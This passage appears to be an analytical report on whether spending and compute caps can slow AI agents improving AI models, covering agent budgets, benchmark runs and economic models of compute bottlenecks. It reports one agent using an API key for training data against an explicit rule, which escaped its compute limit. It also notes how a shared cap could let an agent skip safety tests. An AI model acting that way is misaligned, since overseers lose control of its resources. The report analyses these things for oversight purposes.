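These controls would help limit training too, since an agent that can't start a large cluster can't run a large training job on one. But they restrict only the size of each machine, and an agent might still start many small ones, so the number of machines needs a limit as well.

### Sharing a budget among employees and sub-agents

Most companies first notice this problem when they get a large bill for tokens. Uber said in April 2026 that it had used up its AI budget for the year in four months, and it now limits each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding tool, according to Mint. An employee with three tools could therefore spend $4,500 a month. The allowance is small by the standards of AI companies. At list prices, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use would spend it in about five hours.

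AI spending varies widely between companies. Ramp, a corporate credit card provider, found that the 1% of its customers with the highest AI spending per employee paid an average of $7,450 per employee per month, while the median customer paid $11. Heavy users can also save money without a cap. Meta and Amazon have scrapped internal leaderboards that rewarded employees for using more AI, and many companies now choose models more carefully. In some cases, Anthropic's Sonnet model costs a twentieth as much as its more powerful Opus.

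Sub-agents make a per-user cap harder to enforce. A lead agent might start one sub-agent to write training data, another to train models and several more to test them. The money for each sub-agent has to come out of the lead agent's budget, or the lead agent could spend more by starting more of them. A lead agent with $500 could give ten sub-agents $40 each, keep $100 for itself and take back whatever they didn't use.

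A shared pool, like the single balance in RSIGym, is simpler than separate allowances and leaves less money unused, but one sub-agent stuck in a loop can spend everyone else's share. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) mentions a human equivalent, in which one student accidentally used up the token budget for a whole course. A pool also needs reservations more than separate allowances do, because several sub-agents may try to spend the last few dollars at once.

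A system with several sub-agents also needs a way to divide the budget among them. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment that compared two ways of dividing a fixed budget among the stages of a project, such as planning, writing code and testing it. In one, an AI agent divided the money directly. In the other, the agent only estimated how the quality of each stage would improve with more spending, and a conventional algorithm used these estimates to calculate the best division. The second method kept more of the quality that the project would have had with unlimited money. Its advantage grew as the budget shrank from 80% to 30% of what an unlimited run would have spent, and as the projects became harder. The agents seemed to be better at estimating the effect of spending on each stage than at working out the best split.

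The finding complicates the use of small budgets to restrain AI research, because better allocation makes a project under a tight cap more productive. This helps a company's finances but makes the cap less effective at slowing capability growth.

### What happens to a half-finished run

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also point out that simple usage limits waste money when they stop work before it produces anything useful. For a training run, the loss depends on how long ago the software last saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights usually stored with the other data needed to resume training. If a run costs $60 an hour and saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop can waste almost $60 of training. Saving every ten minutes reduces the maximum loss to about $10 but takes more time and storage.

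An earlier threshold can prevent most of this waste. With a budget of $500, the system might stop accepting new jobs at $470 and tell the running ones to save their work and stop, leaving $30 to pay for an orderly shutdown. Slurm can send a job a warning signal at a chosen time before its time limit, so the training software can save a checkpoint.

The weights alone may not be enough to resume a research project. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system of 23 specialised agents that turns a hypothesis into a draft research paper. The system saves its checkpoints, the messages between agents and a ledger of its spending, so that a person can continue an interrupted run or find out why it failed. Earlier versions often kept working long after the results were good enough, which wasted money and sometimes made the paper worse. A budget cap alone would have stopped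 them only when the money ran out. The current version limits how many times it repeats a stage, and it is supposed to stop and ask a person for direction when more work seems unlikely to add much.

The method of stopping also affects whether saved files remain accessible. A Google Cloud spend cap leaves stored data in place, and Google continues to charge for it. Disabling billing shuts down all of the project's services, including storage, so a team that relies on this method should keep a copy of its checkpoints elsewhere.

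Tests of the finished model should have their own budget. RSIGym pays for the final evaluation separately, so the platform can still test a model after the agent has spent its entire allowance. The same separation would be useful for safety tests, because under a shared cap an agent could spend all the money on training and leave none for testing whether the new model was dangerous.

Checkpoints also allow a stopped run to start again. This helps a company control its costs, because it can look at the results so far and decide whether to pay for more. But if the limit is meant to restrict capability, a monthly cap may only spread the training over a longer period. An agent that spends $500 a month and resumes from its last checkpoint each time will have put $3,000 of training into the same model after six months. To limit the total, the system would have to store the accumulated cost with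 each checkpoint and continue the count from there when training resumes.

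## How much can an agent improve a model on a small budget?

An agent with a few hundred dollars can make a small model much better at some tasks, such as competition mathematics, but only slightly better at others. The result depends heavily on how the agent uses the money. Agents often stop well before they reach their limits, and some of their largest gains come from rewriting the software around a model without training the model. A budget that leaves room for ordinary research may therefore do little to slow capability growth.

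### Thirty runs at $500 each

Meng and colleagues compared six research agents in RSIGym: Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent carried out a separate project for each of five benchmarks, with a budget of $500 per project. It could change the training data, the training settings and the harness. All 30 projects started from the same small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, and a very simple harness.

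The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and SkillsBench (science, office and finance tasks). In the final test, each improved system had three attempts at every task.

The starting model was much better at some benchmarks than others, so a plain average of the gains would be misleading. Meng and colleagues instead calculated what share of the gap to a perfect score each agent closed, and averaged this over the five benchmarks. They call the result the RSI-Index, after recursive self-improvement:

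RSI-Index = average of (final score − initial score) ÷ (1 − initial score)

An index of 0 means no improvement, 1 means perfect scores, and a negative number means the model got worse. Opus 5 raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 17.67% to 50.33%, a gain of 32.66 points out of a possible 82.33, or about 40% of the gap to a perfect score. It closed 97% of the gap on AIME, 66% on GPQA, 20% on SkillsBench and 18% on Terminal-Bench. Its average across the five benchmarks is 0.4809, the highest of any agent.

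| Research agent | RSI-Index | Spending, out of $2,500 | Hours, including final tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4809 | $1,910.39 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4528 | $2,083.50 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.4343 | $1,095.60 | 39.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.4093 | $1,342.53 | 19.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3321 | $861.75 | 17.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2079 | $161.73 | 16.0 |

The agents improved the target in 29 of the 30 runs. The exception was GPT-6 Sol's run on GPQA, where the score fell by one point. With the same $500 budget, every agent closed at least 75% of the gap on AIME, but none closed more than a quarter of it on Terminal-Bench or SkillsBench.

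These results have several limits. The target model was small, and the agents had seen the test tasks during development. Meng and colleagues ran each combination of agent and benchmark only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The platform trained the target with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a much smaller set of added ones. The same work on a frontier model would cost far more. None of the improved systems went on to do research, so the experiment didn't test whether the gains would build on each other.

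### A cap that no agent reaches

Meng and colleagues conclude that spending does not explain the ranking, which is true among the top four agents. Opus 5 beat Opus 5.5 while spending less, and DeepSeek beat Astra while spending $247 less. Across all six agents, rank is more closely related to spending. The two that spent the most came first and second, and the two that spent the least took the last two places.

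This doesn't show that more money would have helped the weaker agents. They had the same allowance as the others and chose not to use all of it. The OpenAI agents ended their searches early, after 9 to 12 hours of research over five runs, compared with 24 to 37 hours for the two Claude agents. GPT-6 Sol submitted its systems for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench without completing a development test on either. The Claude agents spent longer finding out why the model failed, which probably explains their higher bills and some of their better scores.

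Early spending also seems to have bought more improvement per dollar than later spending. GPT-6 Sol spent about 8% as much as Opus 5 and reached 43% of Opus 5's index.

Meng and colleagues then gave Opus 5 and Astra $1,000 instead of $500 for new runs on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Three of the four scores improved, but Astra's gains were small, with 7 more successes in 300 attempts and 5 more in 267. Opus 5 scored six points lower on Terminal-Bench. Neither agent spent its full $1,000. With only one run for each combination, the results show no clear effect of doubling the budget.

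A cap that an agent never reaches can still protect a company from an unexpected bill, since it would stop a run that went wrong, but it can't slow capability growth by stopping work. To do that, the cap would have to be lower than what the agent would otherwise spend, which varies widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol averaged $32 per run and Opus 5.5 averaged $417, so a cap of $200 per run would have cut off some of Opus 5.5's work without affecting GPT-6 Sol. Meng and colleagues didn't try budgets below $500, so it isn't clear how low a cap would have to be before the improvements shrank much.

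A spending cap might affect how an agent plans even if the agent never reaches it. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 spent $440 of a $500 budget and $869 of a $1,000 budget, or 88% and 87%. With only two runs, the percentages could easily match by chance. But RSIGym agents can see their balance, and an agent that plans around its budget would spend more under a higher cap.

### Better results without training

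In separate runs, Meng and colleagues let Opus 5 change only one part of the system. When it could change only the training data, the target succeeded on 6 more of 300 attempts on SWE-bench and 5 fewer of 267 on Terminal-Bench. When it could change only the harness, scores rose by 16.7 points on SWE-bench and 12.0 on Terminal-Bench, which shows that an agent can achieve large gains without changing the model's weights. The harness runs used a different model, which had already been through post-training, so the two results can't be compared to work out how much of Opus 5's overall result came from the training data and how much from the harness.

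Many of the changes were ordinary software fixes. In another experiment, Opus 5 worked on an existing harness from DeepSeek. It read the logs and found that the model sometimes stopped when a long output was cut off, treated a task as finished without checking, or shut down background programs the task needed. After Opus 5 fixed these faults, the Terminal-Bench score rose from 30.3% to 40.8%, and the number of tasks the model solved on all three attempts rose from 15 to 26. Most of the gain came from the first rewrite.

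More training often lowered a model's score. Meng and colleagues examined ten cases in which an agent had used the same harness to compare a trained model with the original, or a heavily trained version with a lightly trained one. The version with more training scored lower in eight cases and one task higher in each of the other two. These were small tests, and training did sometimes help, as when DeepSeek's agent taught its model to stop garbling tool commands.

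In one run without internet access, Opus 5 collected about 2,600 recorded attempts and trained nine versions of the model for Terminal-Bench. Its early data mixed the model's reasoning into its final answers, and the models trained on that data learned to answer without reasoning first. Opus 5 found the mistake and corrected the format, but the version it submitted still scored 7.9%, down from 10.5% before training. The run took eleven and a half hours and cost $469, nearly all of its budget.

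If the aim is to limit dangerous capability, the harness results are more worrying than the failed training, because neither a cap on training compute nor a legal threshold based on training FLOP would count a change to the harness. Some harnesses also raise scores by using extra computation each time someone uses the model. On AIME and GPQA, for example, the agents' harnesses sampled several answers from the model and combined them. This extra computation counts as inference, which means running a model that has already been trained.

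Only one RSIGym experiment had a model work on itself. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, was both the research agent and the starting model for SkillsBench. It trained one version on 472 examples and another on 856, and compared them on six tasks. The first raised the score from 0.58 to 0.75, so Qwen chose it. On all 37 tasks, however, that version scored 0.563, slightly below the original's 0.567. Six tasks were too few to distinguish a real improvement from luck. A tight budget makes this kind of mistake more likely because testing costs money too. This was a single run by a fairly weak research agent, so it is weak evidence about whether a frontier model could improve itself.

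### Ten hours on one chip

A budget can limit hardware and time instead of money. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent one H100 chip for ten hours, internet access, a small base model and a single benchmark to improve. A base model has only been pretrained and often fails to follow instructions. The agents had to find their own data and write their own training software. A full evaluation covered all 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks.

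In the first results, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the untrained models scored 18.1%.

Newer agents do better under the same limits of one chip and ten hours. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), a paper on automated post-training, reports 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 23.5% for Grok 4.5. With chip time unchanged, the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 came mainly from a more capable agent. A fixed hardware limit therefore allows more improvement as agents get better, much as a dollar limit does when chips get cheaper. Rank and colleagues had expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily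 by fixing formats, but thought approaching the official models would be much harder. Opus 4.8 has only just passed the easier stage, though the comparison leaves out newer agents such as Opus 5.

Agents have already trained models that beat the official versions at narrow skills. One agent, based on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's post-trained version scored 67%. The chip time cost at most $30. Google was building a general assistant, while the agent could concentrate on one test, so the agent had not matched Google's work as a whole. But a dangerous ability might also be narrow, and a budget far too small to produce a good general model could still be enough to improve one skill.

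More time helped up to a point. After one hour, agents averaged 10% to 12%. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the tenth. Most agents finished well before the deadline, and some typically stopped after two or three hours. As in RSIGym, a larger budget made little difference to agents that didn't use all of the one they had. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned it because agents often stopped before ten hours.

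The time limit did affect one of Opus 4.5's runs. The agent began training a model to write code on about 203,000 examples, which would have taken almost 15 hours. The job timed out after nearly six hours, with 38% of the training done. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a usable model. It then had time for one more version, which solved 37.3% of the test problems, up from zero. A better estimate of the training time at the start would have saved more than half of the budget.

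PostTrainBench's limits don't cover the model fees for running the agent. For Opus 4.6, a full set of 28 runs cost $600 to $750 in model fees, compared with at most about $840 for chips. Model fees were therefore nearly half of the total, a much larger share than the 5% in RSI Arena, where each agent had far more chip time.

The limits also failed to stop an agent from using outside computation. Rank and colleagues gave the agents an OpenAI API key for scoring answers and told them not to use it for anything else. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged this rule early in one run. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the agent's context window by then. The computation ran on OpenAI's machines, so it didn't count against the agent's H100 allowance.

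### Does it help to tell an agent its budget?

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that small coding agents did not benefit from knowing their budget, although such knowledge might be expected to help an agent plan better and waste less.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, tried to repair 136 short Python programs, with four runs per program under each condition. After each attempt, the agent received the number of hidden tests its program had passed and could try again. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for roughly two attempts. The instructions mentioned the cap in only some runs. Some runs included a placebo, a sentence of similar length unrelated to budgets, because adding any text to an agent's instructions can change its behavior.

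| What the agent was told | Cap enforced? | Programs repaired | Tokens per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| The budget | No | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Nothing | Yes | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| An unrelated sentence | Yes | 60.7% | 992 |
| The budget | Yes | 57.9% | 1,053 |

With the cap in force, telling agents their budget raised the share of programs they repaired by 4.4 percentage points over adding no extra sentence, while adding an unrelated sentence raised it by 7.2 points. Compared with the unrelated sentence, telling agents their budget lowered the repair rate by 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.7. With a tighter cap, the loss was 4.2 points, with an interval from a loss of 8.1 to a loss of 0.2. A running countdown of the remaining tokens made almost no difference, with 58.0% of programs repaired compared with 58.7% for a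 neutral message.

Enforcing the cap had a much larger effect. It lowered the repair rate by 20 percentage points and the number of tokens per repair by a factor of almost twelve. That could be well worth it for a company paying for the tokens, but it is less encouraging for someone trying to restrict what agents can do, because the agents still made 73% as many repairs with 94% fewer tokens. The cap may reduce agents' capability somewhat more than this, since the "uncapped" runs had a hidden limit of 40,000 tokens and a quarter of them reached it.

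The agent also repaired more programs when the cap was larger. On a separate set of 18 programs, it repaired 63% with enough tokens for about one attempt, 71% with enough for two and 82% with enough for four. These caps were tight enough to stop work that would have succeeded, unlike the $1,000 budgets in RSIGym.

Research agents may take more account of their budgets than an agent with only enough tokens for two attempts at a short program, which has very little to plan. A research agent can choose a smaller dataset, skip a test or cancel an unpromising run, and Opus 4.5 did change its plans when it saw how little time remained. Nabi and colleagues had intended to test frontier models on larger software projects but didn't have the money. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to assume that a budget stated only in an agent's instructions won't control spending.

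### A $100,000 project with no training

A cap on training can also miss expensive work by a model that already exists. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was under consideration as an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. If breaking a key would have taken 2¹²⁸ steps, for example, it would now take 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

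The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use, 200 times RSIGym's $500 budget. This money paid for running the model, so even a training cap of zero would not have applied to it. A training cap could have had an effect only earlier, while Anthropic was building Mythos.

A limit on inference would have been more effective. If spending was even, the project cost almost $1,700 an hour, so a $500 cap would have stopped it after about 18 minutes. But the cap would also have prevented a useful discovery. The attack exposed a weakness in HAWK before anyone had deployed the scheme, and its designers withdrew it the next day. An attacker could use the same amount of inference to look for flaws in a system already in use, and a spending limit would restrict both projects equally.

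## Would a fixed amount of compute stop AI from speeding up its own improvement?

A fixed amount of compute probably wouldn't stop AI from speeding up its own improvement, at least at first. A developer could still learn to use the same chips better, and AI agents are getting good at finding ways to do that. How much the limit would slow improvement depends mainly on how well research labour can replace experiments, which nobody has measured reliably. A deep cut in compute would slow it much more than a freeze. Evidence from 2026 shows AI systems getting more out of each hour of experimental compute, but no published study has tracked AI improving itself with all of its compute fixed.

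### A model with two inputs

AI research needs labour to come up with ideas and compute to test them. Economists often describe a pair of inputs like this with a constant-elasticity formula:

Pace = (a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r)^(1/r)

The pace is how fast AI software improves, compared with today. K is experimental compute and L is research labour by people or AI systems. Both equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters. If a is 0.5, 1% more compute raises today's pace by about 0.5%.

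The last symbol, r, describes how easily one input can replace the other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − r). With an elasticity of 2, a company that minimises its costs responds to a 1% rise in the price of compute, relative to wages, by using about 2% less compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when r is above zero, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, but they are complements when r is below zero, and the scarcer input then holds back the project.

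Suppose a = 0.5 and r = −0.2, which gives an elasticity of 0.83. As labour grows without limit, L^r shrinks towards zero, and the pace approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. Research could therefore still become up to 32 times as fast with compute frozen at today's level.

If a cap cuts experimental compute to a tenth, the term K^r rises to about 1.58. Its average with 1 is 1.29, and 1.29^(−5) is about 0.28, so the pace falls to about 28% of today's. The ceiling also falls tenfold, to 3.2. But a hundredfold rise in labour would bring the pace back to slightly above today's.

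The cap would still leave research 83% slower than it would otherwise have been, because without the cut the same rise in labour would have made research six times faster. The table repeats the calculation for other values of r, with a = 0.5 throughout and today's pace equal to 1.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling with today's compute | Pace after a tenfold cut | Ceiling after the cut | Pace after the cut with 100 times the labour |
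|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | 0.32 | None | 3.2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 0.28 | 3.2 | 1.04 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At r = 0 the original formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, K^a·L^(1−a). This case has no ceiling, and ten times the labour makes up for having only a tenth of the compute. At r = −0.4, no amount of labour could restore today's pace after the cut. The immediate loss is similar in all four rows, so a government would learn little about which row applies from only the first months of a cap.

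The formula gives the pace at one moment. To find out whether progress would keep accelerating, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put it inside a feedback loop:

Rate of improvement in algorithms = θ · A^φ · F^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the result of the first formula, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work when they work in parallel. If the exponent φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so a rise in A increases L.

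If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on F, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if φ is above 1. If φ were that high, even a fixed staff of humans would eventually have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, indefinite acceleration requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which might well be true. If it is exactly 1, φ + (1 − a)λ must exceed 1. So with complements (an elasticity below 1), the acceleration eventually ends, though with r = −0.2 research could already be many times faster by then.

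### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024, using 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as would be expected if compute is a good substitute for labour. The estimated elasticity is 2.58. With this elasticity and a = 0.5, a tenfold cut in compute would lower the pace only to 46% of its original level, and two and a half times the labour would restore it.

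The second estimate suggests the opposite. Because large models may need large experiments, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, measured as its research compute divided by the compute in its main training runs. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

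The two results conflict because the price of one operation fell while the largest training runs grew even faster. A near-frontier experiment therefore became more expensive relative to a researcher's wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which is what we would expect if they couldn't do without these experiments.

In the second version, a cap's effect on research depends on whether it also shrinks the main training run. If a company cut its experimental compute tenfold but kept its main training run the same size, its research would slow to a tenth of the pace, and no amount of labour would help. If it shrank both tenfold, it could run as many near-frontier experiments as before, and its algorithms could keep improving at the same rate, although it would be using them to train smaller models.

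The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio wouldn't bias either elasticity, but it could if the true ratio changed over the decade.

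The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 2.58 implies substitutes and 0.89 implies complements. The complements would be weak, with a ceiling of more than 300 times today's pace if a = 0.5. The second estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

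### Forethought's case against a bottleneck

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that compute probably wouldn't hold back a software feedback loop until a late stage. The note responds to an earlier argument from Epoch AI, which used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. That corresponds to r = −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6, low enough for the loop to die out early. Estimates of r from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings from about 2 to 100.

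Forethought gives several reasons why factories are a poor guide to AI research. The industrial estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a feedback loop could multiply research labour by thousands. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whatever they have most of, and fast AI systems might do this in days or weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Researchers can also shrink an experiment, or stop it early once it looks hopeless, and factories have no real equivalent to this.

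A more basic objection is that research depends on experiments, and compute matters only as a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so fixing the amount of compute doesn't fix the number of experiments.

A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that the compute these need doesn't fall over time, because the frontier moves too. Forethought answers that algorithmic progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, at which extra researchers couldn't have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers also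 grew a great deal.

The formula's symmetry is another reason to doubt that compute and staff are strong complements. With r = −0.4, unlimited compute could make a fixed staff only 5.7 times faster. AI companies have increased their compute much faster than their staff for years, so if r were that low, they should have little use for more compute by now, but they are still buying all they can. This objection doesn't apply to the near-frontier version, where the extra compute has gone into keeping up with larger models.

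Forethought concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The early stages look fairly similar across that range. If labour rises a thousandfold with compute fixed, research becomes about 10 times faster at r = −0.2 and 32 times faster at r = 0. If labour rises a hundred-thousandfold, research becomes about 20 times faster at r = −0.2 and 316 times faster at r = 0. Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. The range for r rests largely on judgement, especially the view that fixed compute is unlikely to cap the speed-up below 10 times. Forethought reached that view by thinking through what abundant AI researchers could do and talking to people in the field.

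### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

A cap would also affect uses of compute other than experiments. Algorithmic efficiency is usually measured by how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, efficiency has risen tenfold. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guessed that efficiency rises about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Several forecasts of a feedback loop had used a threefold annual rise. On its own, the higher figure makes a loop look more likely, because it means that past research effort produced more progress than forecasters had thought.

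But Ho argues that much of the measured gain came from using a few old ideas in larger training runs. The main evidence comes from experiments in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older type of network called the LSTM. The modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data.

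If progress works like this, a freeze on training compute would also remove much of what analysts have counted as software progress. The freeze would make new ideas harder to find too, because some innovations look good in small tests but fail in large ones, while others, such as training models to reason at length, would have been useless on a model as small as GPT-2.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate an extreme case with a simple formula:

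Capability = min(A, T) · T

If training compute (T) is fixed at 10, raising algorithmic efficiency (A) from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows.

The real bottleneck may be weaker. Gundlach's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. A lot of progress has come from better data, which may depend less on scale. Ho notes that models improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. One way to use better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. But distillation requires a better model to learn from, so it helps developers who are behind more than it helps the leader.

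The historical record may also be misleading because AI companies expected more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well in larger runs. Under a lasting cap, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs, as university labs already do. Cunningham and colleagues think this might still make rapid self-improvement possible on fixed compute.

Ho leans towards expecting strong bottlenecks and gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance of almost the same event. The two disagree more about how AI research works than about how likely an extreme outcome is.

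### More than one bottleneck

The two-input formula treats compute and labour as separate, but AI labour runs on chips. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish five possible bottlenecks. A shortage of human labour, experimental compute or inference compute can weaken the effect of more capable AI on research, while a shortage of training compute or data can weaken the effect of better algorithms on the next model.

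Under a cap on total research compute, agents and experiments would have to share the same chips, so the hundredfold rise in labour in the worked example would use up some of the capped compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Under a fixed total, growth like that leaves fewer chips for experiments unless the agents also come to need less compute to run.

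*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI agents doing research with fixed inference compute and a fixed human staff. AI progress can raise both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. The feedback loop, in which AI progress speeds up further progress, sustains itself only if both rise fast enough. Running more copies of a limited model eventually leaves the tasks it can't do as the bottleneck, while the fixed compute would support too little work from a model that could do every task but needed a lot of compute to run.

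For each kind of improvement, Tadepalli estimated how many times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both figures have to exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself. The estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The loop sustained itself in 49% of simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved slowest, but did so in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest. Tadepalli left out shortages of experimental and training compute, so 49% is probably too high for a world in which a cap fixes all three.

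AI may also speed up only part of the research. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half of the compute. If AI makes one a thousand times more efficient and can't improve the other, training becomes only about twice as efficient overall. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce growth spurts that end when the unimproved process takes up most of the compute. They cite a METR experiment in which agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

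Cunningham and colleagues also give a rough test for whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their assumptions, progress sustains its own acceleration if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI made them four times as productive over a period when the company's models gained 16 points. That is 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but recent points have probably raised productivity by more than the average.

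The threshold is very uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead rose tenfold each year, as Ho guesses, and everything else were unchanged, the threshold would be about 7%, and the reported gain would already exceed it.

The feedback loop between AI revenue and investment is much easier for a cap to break. Better models earn more revenue and attract more investment, which pays for more chips, which produce better models. A limit on compute would stop this loop even if it had no effect on the software. The cap would have to apply to chip time or FLOP, though, because a fixed dollar budget buys more compute as hardware gets cheaper.

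### Better experiments on the same chip

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of AI research on fixed compute. It measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results. The model describes each experiment to a second AI system, which writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. This second system is the same in every run, so the tested model's programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each run ends after 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

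Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, with the same AI system writing their code. They used the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks as a baseline. If the expert took 40 chip-hours to reach a certain score and a model took 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 has an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

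In the research formula, a higher multiplier acts like a larger K. If the recent trend continued and applied to frontier research, experiments would become ten times as efficient in about ten months, enough to offset a tenfold cut in compute.

That assumption is doubtful because the multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches a given score, not how good its final result is. The quality of the final results after the full 40 hours, relative to the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. For someone trying to limit capability, the final result matters more than the time saved in reaching it.

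The best results also came from recombining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. It found none among the human experts' submissions either, so this doesn't show that the models were worse researchers. But progress could slow once the models have used up the easier combinations. The tasks were also unusually convenient because every attempt got a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

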